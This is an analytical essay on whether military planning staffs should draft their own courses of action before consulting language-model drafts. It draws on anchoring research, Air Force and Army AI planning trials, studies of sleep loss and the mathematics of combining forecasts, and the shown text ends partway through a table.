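# Should military staffs resist anchoring on language-model drafts that beat their own plans?

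## What does it mean for a staff to anchor on a model's draft?

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who analyse a mission and prepare plans for a commander. Much of their work is drafting courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission, described in enough detail to compare. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such drafts in minutes. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who start from a ready-made answer tend to stay too close to it, which they call anchoring. A staff can guard against anchoring by writing its own draft before it looks at the model's, but this precaution is less obviously worthwhile when the model's draft is usually better.

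Suppose a plans cell in a US Army division is on the second night of a two-day planning cycle. The division will cross a river, and the cell is planning how to hold the far bank against an armoured counterattack. It has two options sketched on a map, some open questions about fuel and half a page on where the enemy might come from. One sketch keeps the reserve in the north because the intelligence planner doubts that a bridge on the southern road can carry tanks. Around midnight, a major gives a model the mission order, the intelligence summary and the list of units. A few minutes later, the cell has a finished course of action with phases, timings, artillery positions and a fuel estimate, and it puts the reserve in the south. It looks better than either sketch. The planners correct two unit names, move the start time back an hour and brief the plan to the commanding general in the morning,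 without having finished the northern option or decided against it.

If the draft really was better, the general got a better plan than the cell would have written alone, so it isn't immediately clear what, if anything, went wrong.

### From mission to order

Staffs exist, as Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain, because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, supply data and reports on friendly forces that a decision requires. Armies spread the load across sections that each hold a slice of it. The US Army's method for turning those slices into a plan is the military decision-making process, which has seven steps:

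1. Receipt of mission: an order arrives, and the staff gathers maps, data and the commander's first guidance.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order demands, what forces and time it has, and what it must assume about the enemy.
3. Course of action development: the staff drafts the options.
4. Course of action analysis: the staff wargames each option, move by move, against the enemy's likely responses.
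5. Course of action comparison: the staff judges the options against common criteria.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back.
7. Orders production: the staff writes the order that subordinate units will carry out.

The names come from the Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual that the Army has since replaced. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, covers the steps in the same order.

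A model's draft like the major's enters at course of action development. On paper, the staff can then catch a bad draft in the wargame or the comparison, and the commander makes the final decision. In practice, the staff's checks can be weak. The Army authorises nine people for a division's plans cell, and Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on planning in large-scale combat, estimates that a properly manned cell can complete every step in about two days. But Harrell also reports that observers of large headquarters exercises typically see the cell develop a concept and pass it to targeting without wargaming it. The comparison can be a formality too. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, writes from experience of teaching the process that staffs are used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways", a habit that began well before models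 could supply the first option.

The Army's staff reference guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (December 2020), judges a plan by whether it helps the force act effectively when something unforeseen happens, not by whether events run to schedule. A draft can read well at a briefing and still do badly by that standard.

### What staffs can use in late 2026

American staffs can already do what the major did, at least with some of their material. GenAI.mil, the general AI platform of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. At launch, the department described its tools as certified for controlled unclassified information, which excludes classified plans. The department says over 1.6 million personnel used the platform in its first six months. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini at the end of August 2026,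 and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the three as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion".

GenAI.mil is a general office tool that planners may use for planning. Agent Network, launched in June 2026, supports commanders more directly. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the system will give commanders options "within seconds" and does not select or strike targets autonomously. A department project list describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

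Thunderforge is the project aimed most directly at planning staffs. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the prototype contract to the company Scale AI in March 2025, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. By June, Indo-Pacific Command was about to try the tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). How far the two commands now depend on the tools is harder to establish. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement from autumn 2026, claims a 36 percent cut in planning time. A news item in *Media Monitor* (2026) that promotes the same Scale AI booklet applies the figure only to mission analysis, one of the seven planning steps, and credits it to an unnamed research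 organisation.

Scale AI says that its agents work "always under human oversight", and the Department of War gives similar assurances about Agent Network. We can learn little about anchoring from these assurances, because the planners in the midnight case were also overseeing the draft.

### Anchoring and calibrated reliance

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the classic account of anchoring. People often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and they typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In the best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in groups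 that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent in groups that saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any pull towards it is error. A model's draft does carry information, and moving towards it may be exactly right. Some arithmetic helps to separate the two. Suppose the staff thinks the reserve needs ten hours to reach the river, the model's draft has six, and the final plan has seven. For a single number like this one,

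*final = own + w × (draft − own)*

where *w* is the weight that the staff gave to the draft, here 0.75. In the wheel experiment, 55 points of difference on the wheel moved the median answer by 20, so a worthless number received a weight of about 0.36 when it deserved zero. Whether 0.75 is too much for the model's six hours depends on how reliable the model is about march times over that ground.

Calibrated reliance means following advice as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants, so *w* rises and falls with the quality of the draft. A staff that anchors keeps *w* high whatever the draft's quality. A staff with algorithm aversion makes the opposite mistake and keeps *w* near zero, rejecting a machine's advice even when that advice is more reliable than the alternative.

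Automation bias overlaps with anchoring but covers fewer cases. It means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A cell shows automation bias if it puts its tanks on the weak southern bridge because the software approved the route, or if it fails to notice that a polished draft has no plan for refuelling. People can also anchor on a colonel's whiteboard sketch, or on a draft that is sound. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, lists both distrust of valid machine output and surrender to automation bias under stress among the risks of automating staff work. A headquarters that trains hard against one could well drift into the other. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are more one-sided, writing that automation bias "substitutes deference for judgement".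 That is a loss if the judgement would have been better than the advice, which is in dispute when the drafts are good.

In practice nobody can calculate *w* for the midnight plan, because the cell never wrote down its own answer. Nor does the finished plan help. A staff that checked the draft and found it sound will brief the same plan as a staff that never checked. What separates them is a counterfactual: would the final plan have changed if the draft had been worse? An exercise director could find out by giving some staffs a good draft and others the same draft with a fault planted in it, such as a bridge too weak for tanks. Staffs whose plans depart from the draft at the bridge are relying on it in a calibrated way, at least on that point. Staffs that route tanks over the bridge regardless have anchored. (A staff that ignores every draft would also brief the same plan in both versions,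 so the director has to look at how close the plan is to the draft as well.)

### Drafting first, and the case against it

Under a staff-first rule, planners commit to their own draft before they see the model's. The midnight cell would have had to finish the northern option, or at least write down why it wanted the reserve there. When it then opened the model's draft, it would have found a disagreement about the bridge, and somebody would have had to settle it. The cell's draft would also have provided a record of what it planned without the model's influence.

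It does not free the staff from anchors, though. Tversky and Kahneman found the effect with starting points that people produce themselves. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence begin with 8 × 7 × 6 and 512 among those who saw it begin with 1 × 2 × 3. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted the result upward too little. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a 2006 paper in *Psychological Science*, also reports that people adjust too little from values they have generated themselves. Harrell describes something similar in headquarters. When a plans cell hands its work to another cell, the second cell spots refinements that the first missed "after days of admiring the same problem".

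Both kinds of draft also invite the same over-optimism. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a plan usually succeeds only if every event in a series occurs, but people anchor on the odds of a single event. If a plan has seven phases, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 48 percent chance. People easily forget this when the phases are laid out neatly on a slide.

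So a staff will probably anchor on something, and a staff-first rule makes it more likely to be the staff's own work. That opens the way to an argument against the rule:

1. With the time and people that a staff really has, the model's draft is often better than the staff's own would be.
2. A staff that sees the model's draft first ends with a plan close to that draft.
3. A staff that drafts first ends with a plan closer to its own.
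4. So anchoring on the model raises the average quality of plans, and insisting on an independent draft lowers it.

Human planning is uneven, which gives some support to the claim that the drafts are often better. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls a rehearsal in Germany for a night attack in which four companies were to follow one route into a town. When a company commander asked for the order of march, the senior officers realised that they had none. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, writes that so many battalion planners are young and inexperienced that one person typically ends up writing the plan. The direct evidence comes from US Air Force trials, which scored drafts for viability, meaning whether a plan could be executed within limits such as fuel, time and forces, but a viable plan can still lose. A draft that scores well in a trial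 is also worth less against an opponent who can guess it, which is a further difficulty for premise 1. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, lists predictable results among the problems that armies have yet to solve in bringing AI into planning.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about behaviour, so experiments can test them by varying whether the staff or the model drafts first. If staffs that draft first then move most of the way to a better model draft, they lose little except time, which becomes the only argument against the rule.

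The inference to 4 needs more than the claim that drafts are often better. If drafts are slightly better than the staff's own plans nine times in ten but lose a brigade the tenth time, they are worse on average. The inference therefore depends largely on whether planners can recognise the tenth case. Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine does the work, also affects this inference over time. If planners stop drafting, their own plans get worse, so premise 1 becomes truer every year while fewer people can tell when a draft is bad.

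Other objections grant that the model's drafts are better on average but dispute that this should decide whether staffs rely on them. If many headquarters start from the same model, their errors may be correlated, so their plans could fail together even if each is better on average. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this shared dependence "algorithmic monoculture". Another objection concerns accountability. Canter warns that an agency that automates too much loses its chain of human accountability. A general could agree that the model's draft was the better plan and still want an officer in the room who can explain why the reserve is in the south.

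## Do models draft better courses of action than tired staffs?

The argument against a staff-first rule begins with the claim that a model often drafts a better plan than a staff would with the time and people it has. Most of the evidence for this comes from a US Air Force trial in autumn 2025. The best AI tool there produced workable plans about twice as often as people did, in about a twentieth of the time. But the people were rushed, not short of sleep, and the Air Force has not identified the tool, so it may not have been a language model. The Army trials that certainly used language models mostly tested planning steps other than drafting. On this evidence, a staff can reasonably expect a good tool to make fewer mistakes with fuel, timings and weapon ranges. It is still unclear whether the tool's plan is also more likely to beat the enemy.

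### The Air Force trials

In September 2025, the Air Force held DASH-3, part of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming series of trials, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Six companies and one Air Force team brought AI tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Some problems were ordinary work for air planners, such as an airstrike, while others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports the results as described by Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials. The tools could draft a course of action in under a minute, and the best reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and valid.

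Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution himself, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, allowed an hour for them and kept up the pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing, including about 20 pages of documents ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, but people under pressure forgot or misremembered some of this material.

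So the 48 percent partly measures how well people remember a spreadsheet under poor conditions. The figure is still relevant because the claim is about staffs as they really are, and a division staff in the first week of a war would also face unfamiliar problems with the wrong mix of specialists. But an experienced staff working in its own field with its usual systems would probably do better than 48 percent, and we can't tell from the trial how much better.

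The 97 percent may also partly reflect how the material was prepared. The company behind that tool had normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that its software could process the whole briefing package. The major in the midnight example has done none of this work. The human planners might also have made fewer mistakes if they had worked from one tidy table.

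The comparison sets the best tool against typical people, which somewhat overstates the tools' advantage. If seven tools each produced viable plans 85 percent of the time in the long run, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the top score to about 93 percent on average. Luck on that scale can't explain a 49-point gap, so the best tool very probably outperformed these people at this task. But a headquarters uses whichever tool its service has bought, which may not be the best one. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how the other tools scored, how many plans the evaluators judged or what rules they used.

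Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use by planning staffs. In his team's framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The test problems were also small enough for people to solve in about 19 minutes, whereas a division needs about two days to plan something like a river crossing, which involves far more units whose movements depend on one another. A tool that tracks every missile in a short problem may still fail to keep track of all the details in a longer one.

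The Air Force's previous trial, DASH-2, had gone less smoothly. In July 2025, teams built tools for a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was "on par with human performance" for accuracy. Henley adds that in one case 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude says the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds, compared with three human plans in about 16 minutes, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

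Both accounts can be true. If people chose the wrong weapon as often as the software did, their accuracy was similar, and some of the software's fast plans still wouldn't have worked. But the software's errors were easy to miss, and it produces far more plans to check. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. If 70 percent of plans are valid, three in ten are bad. If each plan takes five minutes to check, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as people needed to write three plans of their own.

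The 97 percent score in DASH-3 is weak evidence that developers had fixed such faults, including the use of infrared weapons in cloud, within two months. The tasks were different, and the simulation could not fully represent weather, the factor that the software overlooked in Claude's example. Human operators added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

It is also unclear how much either trial shows about language models. Ohlund told Henley that the organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH-3 but remained wary of language models without training in military jargon. This suggests that some of the tools used language models, but the Air Force did not name the companies or describe the winning tool. In DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, which looks more like the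 output of a program that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons than of a model that writes plans, though this is a guess. A search program makes different mistakes from a chatbot, so the 97 percent figure may not apply to the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

The Air Force has continued the series in 2026. DefenseScoop reported on a May experiment that combined several AI tools. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a multi-service crew led by a Space Force member and stresses the gain in speed.

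None of these figures measure how good plans are when people start from the tool's draft, which is what matters most for anchoring. DASH-3's headline numbers compare the tool's plans with people's plans, although the operators seem to have built on the tool's drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the tools' outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. We don't know whether the operators fixed the other 20 percent.

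### What language models have done with staff work

At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students did mission analysis in the usual way, while two others built AI agents to do the same job. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-class models. One extracted tasks, assumptions and risks from the orders, another analysed the enemy and terrain, and a third combined their work into a mission statement and a timeline. Weist and Kepley, in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), report that the larger group took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours) and the pair took two (four person-hours), including an hour setting up the agents.

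The quality scores are harder to interpret because they measured how closely the agents' briefing matched the students', with 100 percent meaning an exact match. The briefing reached "60% equivalence", or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. An agent would lose marks on this scale for spotting an enemy route that all 14 students had missed, so the scores can't show whether the agents' work was better or worse overall. Weist and Kepley judge the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students', but they don't mention any graders who didn't know which team had written each version.

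The agents' briefing also left out things it should have included, such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the instructions. A commander may find an omission harder to notice than a clumsy sentence, especially when the rest of the briefing is fluent. Weist and Kepley also acknowledge a concern that a model's neat structure can hide disagreements about priorities that a human staff would have argued out. The midnight cell's unfinished argument about the southern bridge is an example.

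Good mission analysis gives the drafters a better start, but it comes before drafting, so it doesn't show that a model can draft a good course of action. Models have also improved since GPT-4.1, so the 60 percent is a poor guide to what a staff could get from one in late 2026.

The college also tried a model at the step after drafting. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Musgrove in Small Wars Journal, describes how students used one to judge the outcome of each turn in a wargame. When they gave it a detailed list of every friendly action, the results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people had to intervene to keep them realistic. A shorter prompt, with only the main effort and key tasks, gave results that the staff found far more believable. A staff that asks a model to test its own draft might therefore get an overly favourable result simply by describing its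 plan thoroughly. According to DefenseScoop, the intended functions of Thunderforge, the Pentagon project for planning staffs, include both drafting operations plans and automatically wargaming courses of action.

The model also corrected the staff in the same wargame. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly side with 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 percent, which the staff thought too optimistic. When asked why, the model cited the air support, attack helicopters and artillery that were fully available. The planners had assumed, without saying so, that this support would achieve little. When they reran the turn with weaker support, friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 percent, depending on what they weakened. The paper concludes that the model's logic was sound. The reruns show only that its answers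 moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, not that 75 percent was right. But the staff did learn what it had been assuming, which is useful.

Few studies have directly tested how well language models draft courses of action. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir platform to draft battalion plans and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It showed potential in some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent and it handled map graphics badly. Inconsistency is a particular problem if a staff anchors on a single draft, because a second request might have produced a quite different plan.

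*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compares models with officers at analysing battles and predicting their course, rather than at drafting courses of action. Three models and six officers, from new lieutenants to colonels, were given the same ten battle scenarios with names and dates removed. The study ran each model five times per scenario but scored only the fifth run because it was more coherent and complete than the earlier ones, which favours the models. It also planned to check the answers against what happened historically, but at least two of the ten battles never took place. One has Soviet troops fighting NATO-backed paratroopers in eastern Europe in 1969, and the other is a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977. Standard tests such as *MA-Bench* (2026), a new benchmark for operational planning by language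 models, may improve on this.

An older study, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), did play its plans out, in a modified copy of the strategy game StarCraft II. A version of GPT-4 planned an attack over four bridges. Plans gained points for crossing the river and destroying enemy units, and lost points for retreats and losses. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average, and the system generally improved after a person told it what to change. One correction was to split the force and send it towards the enemy's artillery, so the person supplied much of what one would want a planner to think of. The model also lost more friendly units than the expert did. The comparison of losses was unfair to the model, which gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert steered units throughout. On the other hand, the enemy followed a simple script of fixed positions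 and patrols.

That result is now mostly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. The Army still uses COA-GPT as a research platform and took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The article says planning time will fall from days or hours to seconds but doesn't report how good the plans were.

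Scale AI describes Thunderforge as built around language models, so its advertised 36 percent reduction in planning time would be the most relevant result if it held up. *Media Monitor* adds that the test was independent and that the teams' output was at least as good as that of control groups. But neither account names the researchers, gives the number of teams or explains how quality was judged. The figure can be traced only to the vendor, so it is best treated as a sales claim until somebody publishes the study.

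The 36 percent time saving, even if accurate, may apply only to mission analysis. If that step takes a third of a staff's planning time, the saving shortens the whole process by 12 percent.

A model's draft seems more likely to beat the plan of a staff that lacks a logistics officer than that of a staff with a good one. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025 in which students at the Marine Corps staff college could use a language model. They used it mainly for mission analysis, and more readily outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a logistics or information planner. Students working in their own fields often found its output redundant. This evidence comes from surveys and usage records, and nobody scored the plans, but it is consistent with DASH-3, where the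 people did badly on unfamiliar problems. It also fits a brigade's account for the Modern War Institute that AI helped most with clerical planning work.

Readers can easily mistake length for quality in such comparisons. When the Army's college used a model to play the higher headquarters in an exercise for 61 students, intelligence and executive summaries grew from three pages at most to an average of 20. Weist, in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), values the extra depth but warns of "voluminous but shallow products". The added pages also give a tired staff more to check.

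### What happens when the staff is tired

None of these trials deprived planners of sleep. The DASH-3 operators were under time pressure, which differs from fatigue because a rushed planner who has slept can recover when the rush ends. The best evidence on fatigue comes from older studies, and it complicates the idea that a tired staff should let the model draft and then check its work.

Banderet and colleagues (1981), in *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, studied teams that turned requests for artillery fire into settings for the guns during long simulated battles without sleep. The teams stayed accurate on calculations they were asked for, but did worse at work they had to start themselves, such as updating the map and preparing for planned targets before the call came. According to a 1994 review of sleep loss in combat by Belenky and colleagues, a team asked to fire on a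 hospital early in the exercise would check its map and refuse. After about a day, with the map out of date, teams fired without hesitation, although their arithmetic was still correct.

Sleep loss has a similar effect on planning. In Harrison and Horne's *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), ten people played a business game that required them to revise a marketing strategy as news came in. Each played once after normal sleep and once after a night without any. After 32 to 36 hours awake, the players stuck to strategies that had stopped working and had great trouble taking in a changed situation, and their play collapsed. They still did as well as ever on a test of critical reasoning about written passages.

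If these results carry over to military staffs, tired planners should write worse plans, because drafting requires people to invent options and drop them when the facts change. That supports using a model's draft, but planners need the same abilities for an important part of checking it. The midnight cell corrected two unit names and moved the start time, which a tired person can still do. To reject the southern route, somebody had to connect a polished draft with a doubt about a bridge that the draft didn't mention, and Harrison and Horne's players lost something close to that ability.

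Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) report a more hopeful result in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. Participants supervised a simulated industrial process with software that helped diagnose faults, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The software helped them keep performing well at night, and the more automated version helped more. They were also more careful with the software and less prone to automation bias when tired than when rested, apparently because they knew they were impaired and made up for it.

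That result counts against the assumption that tired people accept whatever a machine tells them. But the extra care had drawbacks. The participants did worse on a second task that they had to do at the same time, and a staff officer at night usually has several other tasks. They were also at greater risk of doing badly when they had to work without the aid. The participants could check a diagnosis against readings from the system, but a staff has no gauge to show whether a reserve belongs in the north or the south. The participants had also been awake for only 20 hours, while a staff may go into its second night.

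Fatigue probably harms drafting more than checking if checking means going through a draft line by line for wrong names and sums. It may not if checking means asking whether the plan still fits the situation. None of these studies compared drafting and checking with the same people and the same plan, and none used a language model. A test would be fairly easy to set up. Rested and tired staffs would each write one plan and check another containing a hidden fault, and judges would compare how much worse the tired staffs did at each task.

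The studies suggest some modest changes to how the midnight cell works. Someone who has slept should check the draft for fit. While its members are still rested, the cell could write down its main doubts, such as the weight limit of the southern bridge, so that nobody has to remember them at midnight. A model could also help with tasks that Banderet's teams neglected, such as updating the map, without drafting the plan.

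### What a better draft would have to be better at

A commander needs only one viable option, provided the staff can tell which it is. If 48 percent of a staff's options are viable and it writes three, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 percent, assuming the errors are independent. They often won't be, since a planner who misremembers a missile's range may repeat the mistake in every option. Still, DASH-3's headline figures were measured before people had sorted the good options from the bad, and that sorting could narrow the gap between 48 and 97 percent a good deal.

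Suppose no one sorts the plans, and those that can't be executed always fail. Because the tool's plans are viable about twice as often, the staff's viable plans would have to succeed about twice as often as the tool's viable plans to make up the difference. The staff would need a large advantage in cunning to do that, which is a fair reason to take the DASH-3 result seriously. But DASH-3 didn't measure how often viable plans succeed, and a frontal attack with enough fuel and a sensible timetable can be viable and still fail.

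A faster draft could also improve the final plan in a way that these measures don't capture. If the model saves a plans cell an afternoon, and the cell uses it for the wargame that Harrell says cells typically skip, even a draft no better than the cell's own could lead to a better plan. Using the afternoon to sleep may help too, since Harrison and Horne's players did worse after a night without sleep. But if headquarters shortens the deadline by an afternoon, the cell gains no time and has a draft that nobody has tested.

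## When should a better draft outweigh the staff's own judgment?

A staff can sometimes improve on a model that plans better than the staff does, if the two tend to make different mistakes. For a single number, such as a march time, a short formula gives the weight each estimate should get. For a yes-or-no question, once the model is accurate enough, people who overrule it do more harm than good. These rules fit whole plans less well, because two quite different plans can both work. An independent draft is useful mainly if someone can tell when it is better, and people have often judged this badly in experiments.

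### Two estimates of one march

In the earlier example, the staff thinks the reserve needs ten hours to reach the river, and the model's draft has six. Let *s* be the typical size of the staff's errors on such questions, *m* the typical size of the model's errors, and *r* the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. (Strictly, *s* and *m* are standard deviations, and neither side is too high or too low on average.) The most accurate final estimate gives the model a weight of

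*w = (s² − rsm) / (s² + m² − 2rsm)*

and the staff the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces these weights to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the formula by writing out the variance of the weighted average and finding the weight that makes it smallest.

Suppose the staff is typically off by two hours and the model by one. If their errors are unrelated, the best estimate gives the model 80 percent of the weight and the staff 20 percent, which comes to 6.8 hours. Its typical error is 0.89 hours, 11 percent less than the model's own, so including the staff's estimate helps even though its errors are twice as large. The staff in the earlier example settled on seven hours, which is close to the best estimate under these assumptions.

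The staff's contribution shrinks quickly as its errors become more correlated with the model's. At *r* = 0.25, combining the two estimates improves on the model by only 3 percent. At *r* = 0.5, the best weight on the model is 1, and the staff's estimate adds nothing. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the general condition that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.5 here. Above that, the formula gives the staff a negative weight. At *r* = 0.8, the best estimate of the march would be about 4.7 hours, which is further from the staff's figure than the model's is. Planners should not use that estimate, because it depends on knowing the correlation precisely.

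Seeing the draft first can raise *r*. Suppose the staff would have said ten hours, but after reading the model's estimate of six, it says eight. The new estimate is the average of the two, and the correlation between the staff's error and the model's rises from 0 to about 0.45. The staff doesn't know that it moved exactly halfway, so it can't work backwards to recover the original ten hours. If it treats eight hours as an independent opinion and gives it a fifth of the weight, it ends up at 6.4 hours instead of the 6.8 it would have reached with ten.

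On average, this raises the typical error only from 0.89 to 0.92 hours. Even a staff that copies the model has a typical error of one hour, half of what it would have had alone. The more serious problem is that the staff can lose a warning. A gap of four hours between its estimate and the model's might make someone check the road, but a gap of two hours looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. If the staff moves all the way to the model's figure of six, there is no gap, and it may take the agreement as confirmation.

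Staffs that estimate first are prone to the opposite mistake of giving the draft too little weight, which leads to larger errors in this example. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 data sets, found that people move on average only 39 percent of the way towards advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants gave advisers less than half the weight even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. One explanation, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that people anchor on their own first estimate. A staff that moved 39 percent of the way to the model would have a typical error of 1.28 hours, which is worse than copying the model. It would have to move more than 60 percent of the way to beat the model.

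That counts against a staff-first rule if the staff then combines the two estimates by feel. It isn't a reason to skip the independent estimate, because a staff with both numbers written down can apply a fixed weight instead.

The weight is hard to choose because no headquarters knows *s*, *m* and *r*. Claeskens and colleagues explain that weights estimated from past data often do worse than a simple average because errors in the weights add to the errors in the forecasts. But a simple average only makes sense if the staff and the model are fairly close in accuracy. If their errors are unrelated, the average beats the model alone when the staff's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large as the model's.

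Deciding how much weight to give a draft is even harder when the model is new. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows how good their own forecasts are but not how good the AI's are. If their errors and the AI's are positively correlated, the person is sure to gain from the AI only if it is informative enough, or their own forecasts are poor enough, to outweigh that correlation. When Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments with a language model's, the correlation was 0.22. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian changed it to −0.34. This made the model's own predictions less accurate but slightly improved the combined human and model predictions.

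So a model that forecasts less accurately can still give a more useful second opinion. A staff that already has a plan might similarly learn more by asking the model what most planners would miss than by asking for its best draft. But the prompt isn't reliable. Byun and Wilder tried 12 combinations of prompt and task, and only this one made the correlation negative.

### A second person breaks the tie

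Some planning questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the southern bridge can carry tanks. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine a procedure for such questions. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

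*ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah*

The terms cover the three ways to reach the right answer: the first person and the AI are both right, the AI is wrong but both people are right, or the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They paired people's unaided answers by computer, so no live teams took part. In all ten datasets, the procedure beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The overall gain was 4.45 percentage points.

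Independent tie-breakers improved the results mainly because people who received the AI's advice were reluctant to change their minds. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong. Advised people adopted the AI's answer in only 34 percent of these cases, while tie-breakers chose it in 71 percent, a gain of about eight cases. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. Advised people kept their correct answer in 80 percent of these, while tie-breakers chose it in only 47 percent, a loss of about four cases. The procedure still produced a net gain because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

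The price is a second person's time, which the procedure needed in between 22 and 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

Berger and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the option of simply accepting the AI's answer. The procedure departs from the AI only when both people disagree with it. With two possible answers, this means either that both people are right and the AI is wrong, which has probability *h*²(1 − *a*), or that both people are wrong and the AI is right, which has probability (1 − *h*)²*a*. The procedure therefore beats the AI alone only if *h*²(1 − *a*) is the larger of these, which rearranges to

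*a / (1 − a) < (h / (1 − h))²*

The AI's odds of being right must be below the square of the human's odds. A person who is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The square of that is 16 to 1, so the AI must be right less than about 94 percent of the time.

| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy above which the AI alone does better |
|---|---|
| 48% | 46% |
| 60% | 69% |
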